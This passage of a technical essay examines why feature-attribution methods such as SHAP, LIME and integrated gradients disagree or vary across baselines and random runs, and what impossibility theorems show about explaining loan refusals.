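If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and average zero, removing $X_1$ alone eliminates the interaction term $3x_1x_2$, so a method based on removal gives $X_1$ full credit for the interaction. The Shapley value gives it half, and a method that counts only what $X_1$ contributes by itself gives it none. $X_4$ does not interact with any other feature, but methods disagree about it because it is correlated with $X_3$. A method that ignores correlations credits $X_4$ only with its own linear term, while one that accounts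 for them also credits it with the information it provides about $X_3$.

### Several Shapley values for one applicant

How a method removes features matters most when the features are correlated, because the Shapley values then depend on how $v(S)$ is defined. Sarpong and Commey call $v$ marginal when it fills in the missing features from other people's files regardless of the features in $S$, and conditional when it uses only people who share those features with the applicant. A third version fills in the missing features from a single fixed baseline.

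The rule $2I$ from the earlier example ignores savings and gives the applicant at $(-1, -1)$ a score of −2. Under the marginal definition, knowing the applicant's savings changes nothing, so savings gets 0 and income gets −2.

Under the conditional definition, low savings suggest low income. With a correlation of 0.95 and normally distributed features, someone with savings of −1 has an expected income of −0.95, so

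$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{I\}) = -2, \quad v(\{S\}) = -1.9, \quad v(\{I, S\}) = -2$$

The Shapley values are then

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12(-2 - 0) + \tfrac12(-2 + 1.9) = -1.05, \qquad \phi_S = \tfrac12(-1.9 - 0) + \tfrac12(-2 + 2) = -0.95$$

Savings now gets almost half of the attribution, although no change to its value would affect the applicant's score. The uniqueness theorem allows this result because it requires zero attribution only for features that never change $v$, and savings does change $v$ here. This supports Sundararajan and Najmi's criticism of the theorem.

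Covert and colleagues nonetheless defend the conditional definition. They argue that it is the only way of removing features consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it measures the information each feature carries about the prediction. It is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know whether a model's scores track a feature it doesn't use, such as ethnicity. It is a poor choice for a refused applicant who asks whether the lender took savings into account, because it can assign importance to savings even though the lender didn't consider them.

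### Different approximations of one function

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) presents another framework, which also covers the gradient-based methods. It treats each method as fitting a simple linear function to the model near the applicant. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the fit.

In the worked example, the gradient gives the slopes of the best linear fit in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The result, $(1/3, 2/3)$, is the pair of constant slopes that fits the slopes along the line with the least average squared error. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear function to the scores at the corners, but they weight the corners differently.

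This explains why some pairs of methods agreed strongly in Krishna and colleagues' experiment. The gradient and SmoothGrad did, since both use slopes close to the input. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which are identical if the baseline is zero and the slope stays constant between the baseline and the input. Pairs that mixed the two groups, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, consistently disagreed more.

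Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple functions that an explanation may use, and let $\ell$ measure the error. The distance between the model and this class is the worst error that even the best simple function must make somewhere:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood of the applicant, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the largest error of the best simple function. The straight line from the applicant to the input where the explanation is most wrong is one such neighbourhood. The explanation's largest error on that line is its largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than that of the best simple function.

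For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as debt goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat up to a debt of 2. The best-fitting straight line over the whole range is off by up to 0.25, so $d = 0.25$. For an applicant with a debt of 2, the gradient gives a flat line at 1, which matches the score for every debt between 1 and 2 but is off by 1 at zero debt.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the form of the model, but its result is narrower than its name suggests. The new neighbourhood may include people who are nothing like the applicant, and the explanation's performance there may not matter. Once someone has fixed the neighbourhood and the measure of fit, one method can be the best. Han and colleagues therefore advise users to pick the method that fits the model most closely over the inputs they care about, but a lender must still decide which inputs those are, because the theorem doesn't specify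 them.

Not every method is designed to fit the model closely, either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME attributions change when an analyst converts a numerical feature into bands. SHAP's attributions moved 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, but this may partly reflect how the methods are defined rather than greater sensitivity. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so any change in that difference changes the attributions. LIME's fitted model has a constant term that can absorb the change while the coefficients stay the same.

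### The "different questions" reply

All this supports a common reply to the disagreement problem: the methods don't contradict each other, because each answers a different question. Sarpong and Commey take this view when they write that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. For the worked example, the questions are:

| Method | Question | Debt | Loan size |
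|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the score rise if this feature rose slightly from its present value? | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | How far would the score fall if this feature alone dropped to zero? | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | How much does this feature add when it goes from zero to its present value, averaged over both orders? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | If both features grew from zero at the same steady pace, how much of the rise would come from this one? | 1/3 | 2/3 |

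All eight numbers are correct, and even opposite signs can be compatible. Suppose a risk score depends on the number of credit lines, scaled from 0 to 1, as $4x(1-x)$, so that it is highest for people with a middling number. At $x = 0.75$ the gradient is −2, and occlusion with a baseline of zero gives +0.75. One more credit line would lower this applicant's score, but having none would lower it too. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and who called this "a clear disagreement". The two explanations may have been compatible.

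Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison, sorted the methods into four groups, and traced much of the disagreement to differences in the baseline. However, they relied on simulated data without interactions. If a model only adds up separate effects, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, then occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients with the same baseline all give feature $i$ exactly $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. The choice of baseline is then almost the only possible source of disagreement between these methods. In the worked example, the methods used the same baseline and still gave three different answers, because debt and loan size interact.

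The reply that different methods answer different questions works only if each method has computed its own quantity accurately and that quantity describes the trained model. If two tools both claim to estimate the Shapley value for the same $v$ and return different numbers, at least one is wrong. The reply also fails for a LIME explanation presented as a close fit to the model when the fit is poor. Guided backpropagation can't be defended as answering a different question about what the network has learned, because its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

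A conflict between methods doesn't by itself show whether anything has gone wrong. Researchers have argued over this for attention weights, the numbers that set how much of each word a language network passes on. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports that Jain and Wallace found no consistent correlation between attention weights and either gradients or the effect of deleting a word, and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Neely and colleagues later objected that such a test assumes one of the other methods is close to ideal. Their objection also applies to agreement, since two methods that share a flaw can agree and both mislead.

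### An applicant who hears only "the reasons"

A refused applicant receives a letter with a short list of reasons, perhaps in order of importance, but not the table of questions, and so has to guess what "importance" means. Most people will probably assume the top reason is both what counted most against them and the best thing to change.

In the worked example, suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0.5. The applicant could get the loan by halving the debt, or by asking for 29 percent less money, because $0.71^2$ is about 0.5. A letter based on Shapley values or occlusion would present debt and loan size as equally important, so the applicant would not learn from it that the loan needs the smaller percentage cut. The gradient and integrated gradients happen to rank loan size first, but neither method takes the threshold into account, and with other functions they could rank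 first the feature that needs the larger change.

Even specialists treat attributions from different methods as answers to the same question. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues accepted that different methods produce different values, but still wanted them to "agree on what are the most important features". In the second study, only some of those who answered "it depends" said the choice should depend on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's behaviour near the input being explained. Applicants seem unlikely to make that distinction without help.

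The missing question also limits what an applicant can infer about the model. Attributions of $(1/2, 1/2)$ fit $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2^2$ and any other function with the same scores at the four corners. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that a recipient learns nothing from common methods unless they can assume something about the model in advance. An applicant who knew that the model added up separate effects could learn a lot from a list of attributions, but lenders rarely assure applicants of this.

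The "different questions" reply is convenient for the lender. If every method is correct about its own question, the lender can run several and send the applicant the least embarrassing list without stating anything false. In the credit lines example, the lender could report the credit lines either as a reason for the refusal or as a point in the applicant's favour. Chaszczewicz finds a similar gap across explanation research between the technical problems the methods solve and the decisions people hope to make with them. Stating the question in the letter would let an applicant see which comparison the lender had made, but the lender could still choose the question after seeing the answers.

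## One explanation method with different baselines, samples and settings

A lender can use the same model and explanation method and still produce two different explanations of one refusal. It may have changed the baseline or another setting, which changes the quantity being estimated, or it may have estimated the same quantity from new random samples, which adds noise. In either case, the applicant gets two letters with different reasons and can't tell which of these caused the difference.

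The loan model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$ can show both, with debt as $x_1$, loan size as $x_2$ and the applicant at $(1, 1)$. The Shapley values depend on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline | Who the applicant is compared with | Debt | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | Someone with no debt who wants a tiny loan | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | Someone with no debt who wants the same loan | 1 | 0 |
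| $(1, 0)$ | Someone with the same debt who wants a tiny loan | 0 | 1 |

The person at $(0, 1)$ differs from the applicant only in debt, so debt accounts for the whole difference in score. All three answers are exact, so more computation would not make them agree.

Now keep the baseline at $(0, 0)$, where the true answer is a tie. Two features have only two possible orders, so nobody would need to sample them, but suppose a tool draws ten random orders, as it might with many features. Whichever feature arrives last in an order gets all the credit for that order. The tool reports a tie only if each feature arrives last exactly five times, which has a probability of

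$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 24.6\%$$

In the other three quarters of runs, the tool reports a main reason although neither feature matters more. Two runs give opposite main reasons 28 percent of the time. The attributions add up to 1 in every run, so checking completeness does not reveal the problem.

A random sample of past applicants makes the distinction less clear. Suppose 55 percent of past applicants are at $(0, 1)$ and 45 percent at $(1, 0)$. With all of them as the baseline, debt gets 0.55 and loan size 0.45. With a random sample of 100, loan size gets the larger value in about 13 percent of runs. Each of those answers is exact for its sample but wrong as an estimate for all past applicants. So whether the lender has made an error depends on which comparison it meant to make.

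### Rerunning SHAP on the same model

Hwang and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They used two credit datasets, German Credit (988 applicants, 16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, ten features), and two others on diabetes and income. They trained five types of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables.

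They then ran SHAP five times for each person in the test data, each time filling in the missing features from a new sample of 100 training cases, a sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per person.

Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features in a pair using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of all listed features that appear on both lists. The distance is 0 if the three features are the same, 0.5 if one differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. As a reference, they used the average distance between two random shuffles of a ranking.

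FT-Transformer had the least stable explanations. With random samples of training cases, 28 percent of its run pairs on German Credit differed by more than the reference for a randomly scrambled ranking, as did 30 percent on the diabetes data, 24 percent on the income data and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit. Exceeding the reference did not take a large difference, because it was below 0.5 and a single changed feature was enough.

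A change in the leading feature is harder to dismiss. The figures below are also for FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Run pairs with different leading features | People whose five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, two runs for the same borrower gave different main reasons more than 40% of the time, but this was rare on German Credit. Alice, the refused applicant whose two SHAP runs had no top-three feature in common, comes from German Credit and is an extreme case. No feature was in her top three in more than three of the five runs, while the median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs.

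The difference between the datasets may come from the size of the attributions. Only 6.7 percent of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on payments, so most risk scores are low and there is only a small total to divide among the features. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a small change can reorder them.

### How a distance measure can hide the changes

Researchers often measure stability with the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in the attributions. This measure showed almost no instability, as the share of run pairs above the reference rounded to zero on all four datasets.

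Part of the reason is that Hwang and colleagues set the reference for this measure by assuming that everyone's attributions add up to 0.4, whatever their score. For ten features, their formula gives a threshold of at least about 0.125. Suppose one run attributes 0.05 of a borrower's risk entirely to debt and the next attributes it entirely to income. The distance between the two explanations is $0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.07, which is below the threshold, so they would count as stable even though they have nothing in common.

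### Confident predictions

Brunet and colleagues had found that models that agreed on a score did not reliably agree in their explanations. Hwang and colleagues asked a similar question about a single model, comparing confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6).

Explanations of the confident predictions were generally more stable, but their rankings could still change as much as the random reference. On Give Me Some Credit, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Most of those confident predictions probably concern low-risk borrowers, who would get the loan and need no refusal letter. But a confident refusal can also have unstable reasons, as in Alice's case, where the model gave her a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk.

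Hwang and colleagues also compared retraining the models with new seeds to rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. A lender with tens of thousands of past cases might therefore gain more from a better SHAP calculation than from a more stable model.

### Stable answers to a different question

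Replacing the random sample with a summary can make SHAP more stable. The k-means algorithm can produce this summary by sorting the training cases into, say, 100 clusters and representing each by its centre. The centres are nearly the same on every run, so the explanations barely change.

But a centre is an average, and a model's score for an average person usually differs from its average score for real people. Suppose the loan model's past applicants are three people with no debt and loan sizes of 0, 0.5 and 1. To find the score when only the applicant's debt is known, SHAP sets debt to 1 and averages the squares of the three loan sizes, which gives 0.42. Using the centre, $(0, 0.5)$, gives 0.25 instead. The Shapley values for debt and loan size are $(0.71, 0.29)$ with the real people and $(0.625, 0.375)$ with the centre. Rerunning the tool with the centre gives the same values each time.

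Hwang and colleagues used the Give Me Some Credit dataset to compare explanations based on several kinds of sample with explanations based on the full training data. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation 89 percent of the time with a K-means sample and 6 percent of the time with a random sample. Across all five types of model, the K-means figure was between 78 and 90 percent. The comparison is cleaner for the decision tree than for the neural networks, because some of the neural networks' scores did not match exactly between the sampled and full-data runs.

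A lender that picks the method whose results vary least between runs could thus get the answer furthest from the one it wanted. K-means is defensible if the lender means to compare the applicant with 100 typical profiles, but misleading if the lender says it compared the applicant with its past customers.

A newer technique, Compress Then Explain, selects 100 cases that together resemble the whole dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs of runs with different leading features from 42.9 to 32 percent. On German Credit and the diabetes data, the share was slightly higher than with random samples.

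### Baseline images for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients with one fixed baseline makes no random draws, so a rerun always returns the same numbers. A different baseline can still change them. Koenen and Wright simulated an outcome that is the sum of four separate effects, one of which is the value of a feature $X_2$ that averages 2. For a case with $X_2 = 2$ and an accurate model, integrated gradients gives that feature an attribution of 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the average.

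Any feature that matches its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, as black pixels do with a black baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example in which a patient's blood sugar and its baseline are both zero. Integrated gradients would give blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal. With photographs, replacing the black baseline with another single colour only means that pixels of that colour get zero attribution instead.

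Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives for images:

- **The most distant image.** Every pixel is as far as possible from its value in the photograph. No pixel matches, but this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.
- **A blurred copy.** This favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred.
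- **Random noise.** Some pixels match the photograph by chance and get almost no credit.
- **Other training images.** These are realistic, but a single one can also match the photograph in places.

When the baselines are noise or training images, the usual solution is to average the attributions over many of them. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, draws a new baseline and a new point on the path for every sample. Averaging removes the chance matches, but the user still has to choose which collection the baselines come from.

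Completeness helps to detect when a sum uses too few steps, because the total is then wrong. For the loan model with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, ten steps that each use the gradient at the end of the step give $(0.385, 0.77)$, which adds up to 1.155 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the total is 1.015. But the check can't detect an unsuitable baseline, because exact integrated gradients are complete for every baseline.

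It is also hard to test which baseline is best, and Sturmfels and colleagues don't pick one. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 images and measured how fast the network's score fell. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. The test has to represent missing pixels somehow, so it may favour a baseline that represents them the same way.

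More recent results don't establish which baseline is best either. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy, on a test where higher is better. But *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when twelve baselines were tested with a variant of the method, the baseline's effect depended on the network and followed no general pattern. *FRInGe* (2026) proposes defining the reference by the network's predictions instead of by pixel values, which avoids choosing an image but still requires choosing a reference.

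### LIME's neighbourhood and its random points

LIME has both problems, because the user chooses the width of the neighbourhood and the tool fills it with random points. If the applicant's debt is fixed at 1, the loan model's score is the square of the loan size. The slope is 2 very close to a loan size of 1, but the best straight line through points spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1. Widening the neighbourhood therefore moves the coefficient from 2 towards 1, and each value is correct for its own neighbourhood.

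Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found on a toy dataset that a wider neighbourhood made LIME's coefficients vary less from run to run, but made its straight line fit the model less well. The coefficients vary more in a narrow neighbourhood because few of the random points carry much weight. With their tool, the user sets how good the fit must be, and the tool searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it.

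They tested the tool on a model that predicts the risk of death, requiring the same fit for two people. The explanation for a 49-year-old needed a narrower neighbourhood and was less stable than the one for a 65-year-old, probably because the model curved more sharply near the younger person. A single neighbourhood width for everyone would therefore suit some people better than others.

LIME's default penalty on large coefficients can also distort the explanation. In a narrow neighbourhood, the weighted errors are so small that the penalty outweighs them and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, since its points come from the model and contain no noise.

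In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 39,418 cases from Italian lenders and ran LIME ten times for one customer whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. With suitable settings, the runs gave the same main reasons, a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments. With a poorly chosen width and penalty, each run gave a different explanation.

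Visani and colleagues propose two indices of stability. The first measures how often pairs of runs select the same features, and the second measures how often the 95 percent confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap. A noisy explanation can score well on the second index because very wide intervals overlap easily. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that neither index measures whether the explanation fits the model.

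### Patch sizes, image regions and seeds

Image explanation methods have many more settings. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several attribution methods on 1,735 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. Changing only the random seed altered LIME's maps, as did increasing its samples from 500 to 1,000.

The size of the blank patch affects an occlusion map. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and slid patches of different sizes across the image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank map, because the network still recognised the ball with a small part covered. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the maps made with large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the size of the important object can't tell which patch size to choose.

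They also compared how much different settings affect the quality of LIME's maps. They scored each map by adding pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and recording how quickly the network's confidence rose. Changing the number of regions into which LIME divides an image affected the average score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

The seed can still matter for a single image, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over all 1,735 images before comparing them. A new seed improves some maps and worsens others, so most of its effect cancels out in the average, while a new number of regions can shift many scores in the same direction. If the seed's effects on different images are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42. For a single image, the number of regions might then matter only about three times as much as the seed.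 Average quality scores can therefore stay steady across seeds even when the explanation one person receives changes.

### What more computing removes

More computing reduces the error in estimating a quantity, but it can't determine which quantity to estimate:

| Method | More computing reduces the error from | The user still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Too few feature subsets or too few background cases | The population that supplies the background cases |
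| Integrated gradients | Too few steps, or too few random baselines | The baseline or the collection of baselines |
| LIME | Too few random points | The width, the penalty and the division into features |
| Occlusion | Too few patch positions | The patch's size and colour |

Hwang and colleagues found that on Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background cases instead of 100 reduced the share of FT-Transformer's run pairs with different top three features from 49 to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases reduced it to about zero. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of the neural networks' run pairs still differed with the full training data. SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 features, and more background cases can't correct for the missing subsets.

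The computing time needed for a larger background sample is manageable when explaining one refusal, though it is long for research on thousands of people. One SHAP run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background cases, using 1,600 cases would take under three minutes per borrower, and using all 36,000 training cases would take about an hour.

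Extra samples can't settle a true tie. In the loan model, going from ten random orders to 1,000 reduces the standard error from 0.16 to 0.016, and the two numbers get closer to one half each. But an exact tie becomes even rarer, at about 2.5 percent of runs, and chance still determines which number comes first. The order of the reasons in a letter would therefore remain arbitrary however long the tool ran.

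More samples can also obscure a difference the user wants to see. Bansal and colleagues found that averaging SmoothGrad's gradient over more noisy copies of an image made its maps for an ordinary network up to 1.4 times as similar to those for a network trained to withstand small changes in the pixels. The two networks differ in their sensitivity to such changes, so the smoother maps could mislead someone checking for that sensitivity.

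A lender can hide the variation by fixing the random seed. Every rerun then returns the same explanation, but its sampling error is as large as before. If the lender tries several seeds first, it can also choose which explanation the applicant receives.

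## What impossibility theorems prove about feature attributions

Suppose a lender computes exact Shapley values, with no sampling error, and states its baseline in the refusal letter. The applicant may still be unable to tell from these values whether paying off some debt would lower the risk score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the model could be almost any function, no way of reading such attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

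### Two opposite models with the same attribution

Take a model with one feature, debt. The baseline is a debt of 0 and the applicant has a debt of 1. Here are two possible risk scores:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. But $f_A$ rises with debt everywhere, while $f_B$ peaks at 1.5 and is falling at the applicant's debt level.

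Because debt is the only feature, SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method attribute the whole difference in score to it. Its attribution is therefore 1 under both models. But if the applicant pays off a tenth of the debt, the score falls to 0.9 under $f_A$ and rises to 1.2 under $f_B$.

A feature can also get an attribution of zero when it does affect the score near the applicant. Let a third model equal $f_A$ for debts above 0.8 and $1 - x/4$ below that. It treats the applicant and everyone with a similar debt exactly as $f_A$ does, but its score at the baseline is 1, so debt gets an attribution of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that drew the unsupported inference that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results if its Shapley value was near zero.

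### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has four premises:

- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the applicant that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich. It contains functions that behave in any way of interest inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it.

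SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, meet the last because they can reproduce any continuous function made of linear pieces.

The user wants to distinguish two behaviours near the applicant, such as a rising score and a falling one. A test takes the attribution and returns the probability of answering "falling". Its specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer over all models that rise in the specified way, and its sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models that fall in the specified way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

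$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin already achieves a sum of 1, as does always answering "rising".

To prove this, they keep the chosen behaviour $g$ inside the neighbourhood, which reaches a distance $\delta$ on either side of the applicant's value $x$. They then attach a straight line outside it and tilt the line until the attribution equals any chosen number $\phi$. If the baseline is a single value $x'$ below the neighbourhood, the line needs a slope of

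$$\frac{g(x-\delta) - g(x) + \phi}{x - \delta - x'}$$

With $g(x) = 3 - 2x$, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\phi = 1$, the slope is 2, which gives the model $f_B$. The model can ignore any other features, and by linearity debt still gets the same attribution as before.

A model with the rising behaviour and one with the falling behaviour can therefore have the same $\phi$. A test that is given only this number must return "falling" with the same probability $r$ for both models. It is correct with probability $1 - r$ for the rising model and $r$ for the falling one, and these add up to 1. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case values, so each is at most as high as the result for one of these two models, and their sum is at most 1.

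The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what users can learn from methods that are both complete and linear. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their appendix. Later papers have misreported the theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that it shows no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

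It also goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, because here the failure is in the applicant's own neighbourhood. Under their theorem, an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood could be full of people unlike the applicant.

### How much depends on the worst case

The theorem needs only one misleading pair of models, and a training program doesn't deliberately pick the most misleading function. The theorem also doesn't require the two models to be accurate. A lender that knew $f_B$ fitted its past borrowers badly could rule it out. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the data or the training method might help rule out such models in practice.

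They therefore also studied an average case. Their models have the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the case is at $x = 1$. Suppose $n = 2$ and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. Completeness gives $x$ an attribution of $0.36a - 1$, while the slope at the case is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is between 25 and 50 percent for a range of powers and baselines. Their proof requires the baseline to average zero, but this condition is missing from the stated result.

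Knowing more about the model can remove the problem. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its exact weight. If the lender guarantees that more debt never lowers the risk score, $f_B$ is ruled out. The applicant then knows the direction of debt's effect without any attribution, but still can't tell from the attribution whether a small change in debt would change the score. The theorem applies only to features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no features.

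The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. For a smooth score, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change in the features. Bilodeau and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for any required precision, a single neighbourhood size works for all models with a gradient at the case. But in their proof, the size depends on the model. No single size can work for all models, because a score that is flat at the case and climbs steeply just beyond it has the same gradient there as a score that never changes.

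### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

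SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The direction test probably made SHAP and integrated gradients look worse than necessary. A higher attribution counted as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output, which is how some earlier studies had used attributions. But under the earlier repayment rule $2I$, an applicant with an income of −1 gets an attribution of −2, even though raising that income would raise the score. A test based on the sign would fail for everyone with a below-average income, even though the model is linear.

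This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average, since no value can be below the minimum. A user who knows the baseline could correct for the sign, so these experiments don't show that the attributions contained no useful information. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible test.

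### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then run the model on the inputs that would answer it. For example, a lender who wants to know what happens if an applicant pays off a tenth of the debt can run the model once more with the debt reduced by that amount.

Finding out whether the score changes anywhere within a range takes more runs. Suppose the score can't change faster than the debt does, and the lender wants to detect any change of at least 0.01 in the score as debt increases by up to 0.05. Five evenly spaced runs are enough. If the score at some debt differs from the original score by at least 0.01, it also differs at every debt less than 0.01 away, and at least one of the five runs will test one of those debts.

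The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. With ten features and similar numbers, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random runs would detect a change more than 90 percent of the time. That may still be feasible for a lender. The SHAP calculations that Bilodeau and colleagues ran for their tables used about 50,000 runs per case, combining 500 subsets of features with 100 background cases. An applicant, however, usually can't run the model and has to rely on the lender to do it.

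### Features that could not have changed the decision

Applicants may have a simpler question than how the score responds to small changes, namely which features the refusal depended on. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define this dependence logically in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also never belongs to a minimal set of changes that would reverse the decision.

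Suppose a lender approves a loan (output 1) only for people who have both a job and collateral. An applicant has collateral but no job. Having no job guarantees the refusal, so collateral is irrelevant to it. To compute Shapley values, assume that all four combinations of job and collateral are equally common. The approval rate is then 1/4 among everyone, 1/2 among people with collateral, and 0 among people without a job. Collateral gets

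$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = \tfrac18$$

and the lack of a job gets −3/8. Collateral has a positive attribution although neither having it nor lacking it could have changed this decision.

The ranking is still sensible here, but it can go wrong with more features. Huang and Marques-Silva give the full table of outputs for a function of four yes-or-no features. For the case $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, where the output is 0, the minimal sufficient sets are features 1 and 2, and features 2 and 4. The Shapley values calculated from the table are:

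| Feature | Relevant to the decision? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.333 |
| 3 | No | 0.083 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 |

The irrelevant third feature ranks above the fourth, which has an attribution of zero. Yet changing feature 1 alone would not reverse the decision, while changing features 1 and 4 together would. A person who took the zero to mean that feature 4 made no difference would miss that option. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

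An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), had reported examples of such failures, found by searching only functions with very few features. The failures might therefore have been limited to small cases. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that functions with these failures exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the failure.

This proves that misleading rankings exist, but it doesn't show how often trained models produce them. Huang and Marques-Silva also assume that every combination of values is equally common, which is unrealistic for applicants. The collateral example doesn't depend on that assumption. If a share $p$ of people have jobs, a share $q$ have collateral, and the two are independent, collateral's attribution is $p(1-q)/2$, which is zero only if nobody has a job or everyone has collateral.

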